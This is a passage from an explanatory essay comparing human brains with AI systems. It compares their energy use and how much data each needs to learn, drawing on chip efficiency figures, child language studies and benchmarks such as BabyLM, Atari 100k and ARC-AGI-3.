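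The agents may still have been the more efficient way to get the work done. A programmer's body, including the brain, uses about 100 watts, and Hausfather estimates that his laptop uses about 50 more. At that rate, an average request breaks even on energy if it saves a programmer one hour, with a range of 24 minutes to nearly two hours. Some requests surely save more time than that, while others only fix a typo, and nobody has timed people on the same set. Hausfather also describes himself as a heavier user than most. Another analyst, Simon Couch, estimated 41 watt-hours for a typical session, compared with about 600 for Hausfather's.

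AI agents sometimes fail, so *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes dividing the energy they use by the number of goals they achieve. An agent that uses 150 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds half the time uses an average of 300 watt-hours per success. The same correction applies to people, who also abandon or botch some of their work.

### Training a person and training a model

On 20 February 2026, at an event in New Delhi, a journalist asked Altman about the electricity AI needs. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. He mentioned 20 years of life and the food a person eats in that time, as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought it fairer to compare the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question,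 and said that AI had probably already caught up with people on that measure.

Altman's figure for ChatGPT supports the last claim for short chats, as the comparison with speech shows, but not for every use of AI. He published the figure before GPT-5's release.

His analogy with childhood can be tested by comparing energy use. Over 20 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, and a 100-watt body uses about 17.5. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours, enough to run about 88,000 brains or nearly 18,000 whole bodies for 20 years. Smaller models take much less energy to train. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as one human body uses in 25 years.

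However, one training run can serve many users, so its energy use can be amortised, or spread over all later uses of the model. If Grok 4 answered a billion messages a day for a year, each message's share of the training energy would be 0.85 watt-hours, which the brain uses in about two and a half minutes. (OpenAI reported a billion messages a day for ChatGPT in December 2024.) With ten million messages a day, the share would be 85 watt-hours, or over four hours of brain time. An unpopular model can therefore be very inefficient even if each reply takes little energy.

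Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computation at each of three AI companies. The rest went on experiments, failures and models that the companies never released. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The brain uses that much energy in about 108 seconds, so for a popular chatbot, including development energy doesn't change the comparison with the brain much.

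The energy used to train a person is spread over less work than the energy used to train an AI model, because a company can copy a trained model onto as many machines as it can afford, while every new lawyer has to learn the law again. If someone works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, the 3.5 megawatt-hours that their brain used while they were growing up comes to 44 watt-hours per hour of work, more than twice what the brain uses during that hour.

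Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized Altman's remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. An article that Kritik Bakış reposted as *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made a similar comparison a week earlier.

Children and adults need food whether or not anyone uses a chatbot, so the energy for training and running a model is extra, unless the model replaces something else that uses power. Low energy use per answer can show that a machine is efficient, but not that using it saves energy overall.

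Altman's point about evolution doesn't support his argument either. If 100 billion people lived for 30 years on average, their brains used about 500,000 terawatt-hours, more than a thousand times what all the world's data centres use in a year. But language models learned from what those people wrote, so anyone who counts that energy towards a person's total has to count it towards the model's as well.

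### Operations per joule

Engineers often rate chips by operations per second per watt, which is the same as operations per joule. Olin-Ammentorp puts the brain on this scale by counting one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.7 spikes a second on average and 20 watts, the result is

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × 0.7 ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule

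Most of the 170 AI chips and systems that Olin-Ammentorp considered fell below even the lower figure, but a few that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit integers came close to it or passed it.

On paper, the best chips are now within the range estimated for the brain. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or 2.8 × 10¹² per joule. Hausfather reports that the newer B300, at its lowest precision, needs about a quarter of the energy per operation, which would bring it to around 10¹³ per joule. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year, which doubles efficiency every two years. Hausfather also reports a 150-fold gain since 2016, but doubling every two years would yield only about 32-fold in a decade. Much of the difference probably comes from the switch to shorter, less precise numbers.

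The brain's figure is much less certain than the chips'. Using Lennie's 0.16 spikes a second would cut it to less than a quarter. Allowing 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse, the top of Carlsmith's range, would raise it a hundredfold. The chips' figures are peak ratings for the chip alone, and a chip waiting for data from memory does far less.

Counting operations is also a poor way to measure work, because many of the multiplications on a conventional chip hardly affect the answer. A chip that matched the brain's operations per joule could still use far more energy than the brain on the same task, or less if it ran a better program.

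### Neuromorphic chips

Some engineers try to save energy by copying more of the brain's design. Riaz's *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* describes neuromorphic chips, which copy the brain's sparse signalling and keep memory close to the processing circuits. Event cameras are similarly sparse, because each pixel sends a signal only when the scene in front of it changes, so a still scene takes very little power.

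The early measurements come from small tasks. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses, and used about 63 milliwatts while it detected people and vehicles in low-resolution video. In 2018 Peter Blouw and colleagues trained a small network to recognise a spoken phrase and ran it on several chips. Intel's neuromorphic chip, Loihi, used about a fifth as much energy per decision as a low-power AI chip and about a hundredth as much as a graphics processor. But the chips received one input at a time, and graphics processors are least energy-efficient when used that way.

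Larger systems are still far less efficient than the brain. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. That is as much power as 130 brains use, for about one seventy-fifth as many neurons as one brain has. Intel says the system can run its neurons 20 times as fast as a brain does. Even after dividing its power by 20 to account for that speed, a version with 86 billion neurons, as many as the brain has, would need nearly 500 times the brain's power.

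IBM had a better result with language by borrowing only part of the brain's design. Its NorthPole chip keeps a model's weights next to the arithmetic circuits but doesn't use spikes. In 2024 IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole cards, which produced about 28,000 tokens a second at 672 watts. That is about 0.02 joules per token, far below a speaker's 6 joules per word. The comparison favors the chip, because a model this small can't do most of what a person or a leading chatbot can.

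Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside ordinary processors in cameras, sensors and other devices with little power to spare. The Australian company BrainChip already sells one for such uses. None of these results shows that spikes would save energy in a model as large as those used in popular chatbots.

### The largest data centre in brains

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, enough to run 47 million brains. The record for power at a single site has doubled about every ten months, according to Epoch AI. Ostrovsky expects the first phase of a Meta data centre to reach 1.7 gigawatts by early 2028, enough for 85 million brains. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast that the largest single training run may draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, enough for 200 to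 800 million brains.

All the human brains alive today use about 165 gigawatts. Ostrovsky writes that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if present trends continue. These figures show scale but don't measure efficiency, since a data centre can answer millions of people in the time one person takes to answer a letter.

### Fairer measures

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, try to bring the quality of the answers into the measurement. They define two versions of their metric:

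accuracy per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power

accuracy per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per answer

The study tested more than 20 language models small enough to run on a personal computer, using about a million questions. For questions with a known answer, accuracy is the share the model gets right. For open-ended chat, another model judges whether the answer is at least as good as a larger model's reference answer.

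Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose a person and a chip both answer 90% of questions correctly. The person's brain uses 20 watts and takes a minute per question, while the chip uses 400 watts and takes a second. The person gets 20 times as much accuracy per watt, but the chip gets three times as much per joule. Accuracy per watt ignores how long each answer takes, so it makes slow systems, including the brain, look more efficient than they are.

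Measured progress also depends on whether efficiency is calculated per watt or per joule. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, while accuracy per joule rose 18-fold because new hardware also answered faster. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count only the AI chip's power, which suits comparisons between chips, but a comparison with people would have to include the rest of the computer. Accuracy also gives little credit for answering the hardest questions, since a model that improves from 90% to 99% raises its score by only a tenth.

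Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring learning in bits per joule:

η = I(W₁; Z | W₀) ÷ E

Z stands for the facts about an environment that a learner could discover, W₀ and W₁ are the learner's internal state before and after the experience, E is the energy used, and I is the number of bits the learner has gained about Z. A companion measure, for control, is the amount of information an agent's actions can convey to its later observations per joule spent.

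Nobody can write down Z for a language model, so Takahashi and Hayashi use text compression instead. A model that predicts text better can store it in fewer bits. They compare two models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. On a standard test, the smaller model needs 3.44 bits per token and the larger 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10⁸ bits, and its training took about 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per additional joule.

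That number depends on choices unrelated to either model. For example, testing on two billion tokens would double it. Takahashi and Hayashi themselves say that such figures are useful only for comparing systems under the same conventions, and they list what a report should state, including the energy boundary, the time taken and the baseline.

They also prove that the boundary must be specified. If a memory arrives already set to all zeros, a machine could in principle copy information into it while releasing almost no heat. Its bits per joule would then have no upper limit, because the energy used to clear the memory falls outside the boundary.

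For agents that act in the world, Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting idle energy separately from the energy that acting adds. For the brain, that would mean reporting both the 20 watts and the extra watt or so for a task. Measuring a person's learning in bits per joule would be much harder, because nobody can read a person's knowledge out of their brain before and after a lesson.

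## Do people learn from less data than AI systems?

People learn from far fewer words than language models do, and comparisons of human and machine learning usually start with that count. But the count leaves out everything else people take in through their senses. It also doesn't account for how much more a model learns than any one person knows, having read about every profession, in dozens of languages.

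### Words

The psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that young children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or 3.6 to 36 million by the age of three. Frank gives 30 to 40 million as an approximate upper limit. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, puts the total at 10 to 100 million by adolescence, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* uses 100 million for a 12-year-old. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives about 200 million by adulthood, which is consistent with Frank's upper rate, since a million words a month adds up to 216 million in 18 years.

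According to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026), language models often train on 10¹² to 10¹³ words, and the largest may use ten times more.

| Age | Words heard or read | How many times more a model gets from 10¹³ words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 to 40 million | 250,000 to 2.8 million |
| 12 or 13 | 10 to 100 million | 100,000 to 1 million |
| 18 | about 200 million | 50,000 |

Flapping Airplanes' estimate of a 100,000-fold to million-fold difference is therefore plausible as a comparison of word counts. It is less convincing as a measure of sample efficiency, because people and models don't reach the same level of ability. For example, a three-year-old can't summarise a contract, and a model that can doesn't clearly match a person of any age.

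Companies may also have trained their models on much more text than necessary, since text has been cheap and engineers have had little reason to use less. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites evidence that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text. Repetition alone would reduce the text needed only by a factor of four, but nobody has tried very hard to find the minimum for the kind of model people now use.

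### Sights and sounds

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 4 × 10⁸ waking seconds in 20 years. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10⁷ bits a second. Zheng and Meister, who put human output at about 10 bits a second, estimate that the senses gather about 10⁹. A language model's text takes up about 32 bits per token, at four characters a token and eight bits a character. The totals are:

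- one eye's output: 4 × 10⁸ seconds × 10⁷ bits per second = 4 × 10¹⁵ bits
- all the sense receptors: 4 × 10⁸ seconds × 10⁹ bits per second = 4 × 10¹⁷ bits
- a model's text: 10¹³ tokens × 32 bits per token ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ bits

On this count, the person has received between 12 and 1,250 times as much data as the model, so the gap has reversed. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the text and the eye's output contain about the same amount of data.

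Estimates also disagree when the data is counted in tokens instead of bits. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts everything a person senses by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, so people would still need only about a thousandth of the data that models use. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the same sensory stream plausibly matches or exceeds the largest training sets. The disagreement is mostly about how finely to divide what a person sees into tokens. One picture a second at 250 tokens each gives about 10¹¹ tokens in 20 years, while 25 pictures a second at 1,000 tokens each gives about 10¹³. Engineers choose those numbers to suit their models, and the eye has no natural frame rate or number of tokens per picture.

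### People born blind

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that most of this data can't matter much to intelligence. He thinks more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, though he hadn't double-checked the figure. Yet people born blind are about as capable as sighted people, except at tasks that directly require sight. If intelligence depended on the quantity of sensory data, losing 99% of it should be disastrous. Byrnes says the same of deafblind people, and *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes a similar argument about people who are blind or deaf.

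Neither source cites a study, and the argument is stronger for blind people than for deafblind people. The abilities of blind lawyers and mathematicians are well known, but the conditions that cause deafblindness from birth often affect the brain as well. Helen Keller, the most famous deafblind person, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* also says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. That seems doubtful, since signing is language too, and a deaf child with fluent signing parents may get about as much of it as a hearing child. Deaf children who have no language they can perceive in their early years often have lasting trouble with grammar. This suggests that words matter far more than their tiny share of the bits a child takes in would imply.

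The 50,000-fold gap doesn't return even if we accept Byrnes's 99%. Taking 99% away from 4 × 10¹⁷ bits leaves 4 × 10¹⁵, which is still 12 times the size of a 10¹³-token training set. If we start from the eye's output instead, and suppose that the other senses send 1% as much, a blind person gets about 4 × 10¹³ bits, or an eighth of that training set. Blind children still learn about space, objects and other people through touch and hearing, so the objection doesn't show that people could do without contact with the physical world.

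The example of blind people does show that raw bits are a bad measure of how much data people learn from. Most of the bits from the eye are redundant, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar colours and the scene usually changes little from one second to the next. A person who stared at a wall for an hour would receive 3.6 × 10¹⁰ bits through one eye and learn almost nothing.

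Text is also redundant, but researchers can measure how redundant it is. The larger of the two models that Takahashi and Hayashi compared needed about 3 bits per token, so a better estimate for 10¹³ tokens is about 3 × 10¹³ bits. Nobody has a comparable figure for 20 years of human experience. Calculating one would be hard even with perfect recordings, because redundancy depends on what the learner can already predict. A baby who doesn't yet know what the back of a cup looks like gets more information from seeing it than an adult does.

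Byrnes adds that anyone who counts what sighted people see should also count the pictures that models train on. Including them would raise the models' total, and he guesses the increase would be large.

### A child's share of words

Some researchers avoid these problems by giving a model about as many words as a child gets and testing what it learns. The best-known effort is the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023. Entrants train a model on fewer than 10 million words in one track and fewer than 100 million in another. The main tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%.

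After the first round, the organisers reported that the winning design, trained on a small dataset, had scored higher on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. But Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the challenge and related work in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and found that models trained on realistic data generally still do worse than people on tests of syntax. They also found that making the data more like what children hear has mixed effects on the scores.

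The contest is less fair than its word limits suggest, because models can go over the same text many times. The first two rounds set no limit on the number of passes. The third introduced a limit of ten and the fourth, in 2026, kept it, but a model that makes ten passes over 100 million words still reads a billion words. The organisers had defended repetition by arguing that people can go back to their memories of language. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers gave no justification for this argument, and that it assumes a good deal about how children learn syntax.

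The training text also doesn't have to be language a child would hear. The winner of the second round drew a third of its text from the official BabyLM collection, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, a set of synthetic textbooks and stories. Only about 10% of the total was speech addressed to children. A larger language model, trained on far more than 100 million words, wrote the Cosmopedia texts, so the winner benefited indirectly from data the limit was supposed to exclude. The fourth round adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, and its Dutch collection contains very little speech of any kind.

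Minimal pairs may also be a generous test of a model's grammar, because the model only has to rank the grammatical sentence above the ungrammatical one. A person can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version beside it.

Feng, Tan and Frank used transcripts of real recordings from the BabyView project, in which cameras recorded daily life at home from the viewpoint of children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, on the transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, and another copy on all 20 families together. On a test of minimal pairs, the single-family models averaged 55% after about 142,000 tokens each, and the combined model reached 67% after 2.8 million. On a test of everyday knowledge, in which the model picks the more plausible of two continuations, both stayed at 50%, the score expected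 from guessing.

Even 2.8 million tokens is less than the lowest estimate of what a child has heard by age three, and the models got only the words, although the cameras had also recorded the scenes, so these results don't show that a child would do better on the same data. But they do show that models begin to learn grammar from a small amount of text, well before they gain knowledge of the world. In 2021 Yian Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with larger amounts of text. Their models learned most of the grammatical features tested within 10 to 100 million words, but needed far more for common sense.

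When a language model is trained on little data, much of what it learns is specific to the source of that data. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes and tested every model on every home. Every model predicted speech from its own child's home best, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of that advantage came from words that weren't in the training text, which can include names and household terms. A much simpler program that only counts runs of up to five words produced nearly the same pattern of similarity between homes (a correlation of 0.91). For a learner with this little data, two sets of 100,000 words can differ greatly in how much they help, depending on the speech it must then predict.

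### One child's camera

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on images as well as words, using recordings from a head camera that one child wore for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking time and contained some 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The model had no built-in knowledge of objects or words. It learned by making its internal descriptions of a frame and an utterance more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't.

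The researchers then gave the model a word, such as "ball", and asked it to pick the matching picture out of four. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model that had learned from about 10,000 times as many pairs (400 million pictures with captions), scored only slightly higher on the same test, at 67%.

The test pictures came from the same child's recordings, which favoured the model trained on footage of that child's toys and furniture. On pictures of unfamiliar objects against a white background, its score fell to about 35%. The study shows that a simple learning method can get the meanings of some common words from a small part of one child's experience, but not that it learns as efficiently as the child, who wasn't tested in the same way and was also learning to walk, talk and get on with people.

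### Children's word learning speeds up

All these studies compare learners at one or a few amounts of data. Frank asked how much each additional word helps, and found a difference between children and models that a single ratio would not show.

Frank's data on children are checklists on which parents marked the words their child could say. They cover 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, with at least three checklists for each child. Frank fitted a model in which the chance that a child says a word depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

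P = exp(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + exp(θ − δ))

θ = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H

Here t is the child's age, a₀ is a reference age, ξ is the child's basic efficiency as a learner, and H is the number of waking hours. The important number is κ, which measures how fast ability grows with experience. If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts the same, and if it is higher, later hours count for more.

In these equations, the odds that a child says a word rise in proportion to age raised to the power κ. Suppose a child has an even chance of saying "spoon" at 24 months. With κ = 1, the chance would be 33% at 12 months and 60% at 36 months. With κ = 10.6, it would be less than 0.1% at 12 months and nearly 99% at 36 months. The second pattern is much closer to how children learn. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five sets of data. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying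 it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For each word, he tracked how the model's ability to predict it improved as the data increased. This gave a figure of about 1, in the same units as κ. He got the same result whether he followed one model through training or trained separate models on increasingly large samples, starting at half a million words.

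This comparison calls for caution. A child's κ includes everything that changes with age, such as better memory and better control of the mouth, and many children understand a word long before they say it. Frank relied on the fit of a statistical model and didn't test the effect of changing a child's experience. The language models were also small and learned only from text. A large model can often use a new word or notation correctly after one example in its instructions, and a measure of how training changes predictions doesn't capture that ability.

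Still, the gap between κ = 1 and κ = 10 is too large to be noise, so the human advantage in data efficiency grows with age, at least up to age three. Children may need about as much exposure as machines do to learn their first few words.

### Two hours of Atari

Computer games allow a fairer comparison, because a person and an AI system can both start a new game with no experience of it. For years, people learned such games from far less data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II from about 18 years' worth of human games and then 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in well under a year, though AlphaStar reached a higher level, the top league.

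AI systems no longer need more data than people to learn simpler games. The standard Atari 100k test allows a program 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, to learn each of 26 games from the 1980s or earlier. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional human tester, who had also practised each game for about two hours, gets 1. The essay reports that EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, reached a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The median is more useful because a few very high scores can raise the mean. A median above 1 means that the program beat the tester on at least half the games.

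EfficientZero V2 did so with no prior exposure to screen images, whereas the tester had a lifetime of experience with objects, falling and being chased. EfficientZero V2 still does badly at games where a player must explore for a long time before scoring points.

Byrnes doubts that two hours is the right number to quote. The program learns a model of each game, uses it to try out moves before making them, and trains on old play many times. Byrnes compares this with AlphaZero, which learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, for 40 million games in his example. If someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would still want to know about the other 39,999,900. People replay events in their heads too, but he thinks they mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings while they do it, so they imagine instead of taking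 in new data.

Whether people learn from less data than AI systems depends on whether imagined experience counts as data, and that depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer whose robot breaks whenever it falls over may count only real experience, because imagined falls cost almost nothing. But finding out whether the brain has a better learning method requires counting imagined experience too, such as games played in the head, and nobody knows how many of those a brain plays.

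### ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. The third version, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. The games use no language or outside knowledge, only basic ideas that Chollet expects any player to have. At launch, people could solve all of the games, and the best AI systems scored below 1%.

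By September that had changed. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9% under one set of conditions and 62.7% under another. For a human baseline, the foundation had tested about 500 members of the public, who spent around ten minutes on each game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many.

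The median is a reasonable baseline, though easier to beat than ARC Prize's original one, which was the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original baseline rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. The median leaves out people who gave up, so it is a somewhat higher standard than the average visitor's performance.

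Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's internal reasoning between requests. The table combines ARC Prize's published results with Standard harness figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score |
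|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. But the higher scores seem to be a fairer comparison with people, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier and didn't have to work it out again from notes. Whichever scores are used, cheaper models remain far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 5.8% in October.

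ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even after they could finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model works out the rules, it generally needs about as few actions as a person. The foundation doesn't regard this as proof of AGI, since the games are closed-ended and always respond the same way to the same action.

The result covers only learning that happens after the game begins. GPT-6 Astra had already trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, and it could use any general puzzle skill it had gained from that training. A score of 100% shows that a trained model can now learn some new things from as little experience as a person needs, but not that it could have become such a good learner from only as much data as a person gets.

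### How large is the gap?

The answer depends on the stage of learning. Models that build general competence from scratch on 10¹³ words use at least 10,000 times as many words as an adult has heard or read, and the largest models use several hundred thousand times as many. No experiment has shown how much of that text they need. They need far less for grammar alone, since they can learn most of it from 100 million words. If models trained on trillions of words did no better on the BabyLM tests, a lack of text can't be the main reason for the remaining shortfall there.

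The best models have caught up with people at picking up a new game or notation on the spot. But they don't keep what they learn this way unless someone trains them again, and that takes much more data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that each skill a company adds takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and marking schemes, and that the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The gap is probably a factor of hundreds or more, but this is a rough estimate because the essay doesn't measure any one skill.

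The comparison stops making sense for driving. A teenager's 30 hours of practice might cover 1,000 miles, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads, about 200,000 times as many. But the teenager has also learned from a childhood of running about and riding in the back seat, and nobody knows how to convert that experience into miles of driving.

A fair test would raise a machine in the same way. Byrnes imagines a general learning program that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing program could learn to drive this way, because companies would have used it instead of the much harder route they took. In reply, the essay's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with few changes, could learn to drive as well as a person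 from about two years of varied driving. Its network would need over a thousand times as much memory as the computer in a current Tesla has.

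## Why might people need less data?

People may need less data than AI systems because they are born with useful knowledge, have already learned a great deal before anyone tests them, have larger brains than today's models, or learn in a better way. If they learn in a better way, there is an algorithm for engineers to find. The other explanations would mean that engineers already have roughly the right methods and need models that are bigger or start out better prepared.

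### What the genome can hold

A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that animals can do so much so young because evolution has already done much of the learning for them. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its own species digs.

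Evolution can pass on what it has learned only through the genome, which in humans has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair holds two bits, so the whole genome holds 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. A wiring diagram of the brain would take far more. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing where each of 10¹⁴ synapses leads would take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list doesn't include the strength of any synapse. (The roundworm *C. elegans* has no such problem. Its genome could hold a full table of the connections among its 302 neurons about 2,000 times over.)

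The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of the wiring itself. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can describe a large network. Rules can also prepare an animal to learn particular things. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but each map depends on where the pup has been.

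The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have done for people what training on trillions of words does for a language model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, he puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. The correct figure is about a quarter of his estimate, which strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good goals for the learner to pursue.

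He is surely right that no genome contains a vocabulary, but the size of a rule doesn't limit how much data it can save. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same patterns in every part of an image. That rule takes only a few lines of code, and it means the network doesn't have to learn what a cat looks like separately for each part of the picture.

Zador suggests in The Transmitter that an artificial genomic bottleneck could let AI systems learn from far less data. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), which Zador co-authored, describes one that uses a small network as the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in a larger network, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network on a task for a while, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections,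 rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle.

A genome of 1,973 numbers generated a network of 636,010 numbers that recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% after full training. On a harder set of colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than its network produced 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training.

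Surprisingly, the photograph network then learned no faster than an ordinary network that had been trained to the same score. Results on new tasks were mixed. A genome evolved on digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. But a network learning to read house numbers reached 50% correct in 3.2 passes through the data when it was given a compressed copy of only the photograph network's first layer, compared with 4.8 passes when the copy was uncompressed.

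Innate wiring can spare a learner the early part of its training, but there is only limited evidence that it speeds up the rest. It also doesn't require a new learning algorithm. The computation goes into finding the right genome, and Shuvaev and colleagues made that search feasible with gradient descent, which evolution couldn't use. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to find a genome for something as broad as human learning.

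### Games without the familiar cues

People also bring years of experience to anything they learn. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this helps by altering a simple platform game. They kept the rules the same but turned recognisable objects into plain blocks, covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces would bear weight, made things with the same function look different, and rotated the game by 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways.

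Most of the changes slowed people down considerably on their own. Masking the main visual cues together raised the time people took to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Their exploration became nearly random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. An AI program playing a smaller version of the game was barely affected when objects lost their meaning, because it had no prior knowledge that ladders are for climbing or that spikes hurt. But it got slower when similar things stopped looking alike.

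In this game, at least nine-tenths of people's speed came from what they already knew. The share may be higher, since even in the hardest version they could still use their eyesight, their ability to steer and their sense that objects persist. But 20 minutes is still a short time to learn an almost meaningless game, so people may also have a better learning method.

In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues took the opposite approach by giving a program some general concepts that people have, such as objects, physics, agents and goals, and letting it work out the rules of new Atari-style games. It learned the games about as fast as people did. One reader of the essay objected that the program wasn't a deep learning system, so its results couldn't explain why deep learning needs so much data. Another replied that if known methods match people once they have the right concepts, the human advantage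 must come largely from the concepts. I agree with that reply for games, but people wrote the program's concepts by hand, and nobody has a comparable list for law or cookery.

### Learning from a prompt

Preparation helps language models in the same way. A model that has read trillions of words can often use an unfamiliar programming library correctly after reading its documentation once, without any change to its parameters. In each layer, an attention mechanism lets the model's internal description of one token draw on those of earlier tokens, including any examples in the prompt. By the last layer, that description can reflect a rule that appeared only in the examples. Some researchers have suggested that attention carries out something close to gradient descent on the examples, but others dispute this.

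The essay compares this to a child who hears the word "zebra" while someone points at a striped animal. The child already divides the world into animals and other things, so only the label is new.

Training on data other than language can also help a model learn language. In a 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues first trained a model to predict patterns that spread across a grid according to randomly chosen rules. After about 160 million tokens of this data, they trained it on ordinary text, and it learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model starting from nothing. It also did better than a model that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Training on the grids seems to have helped the model learn to infer a hidden rule and keep applying it. The method saved both data and computation, but the savings were tiny compared with the gap between people and machines.

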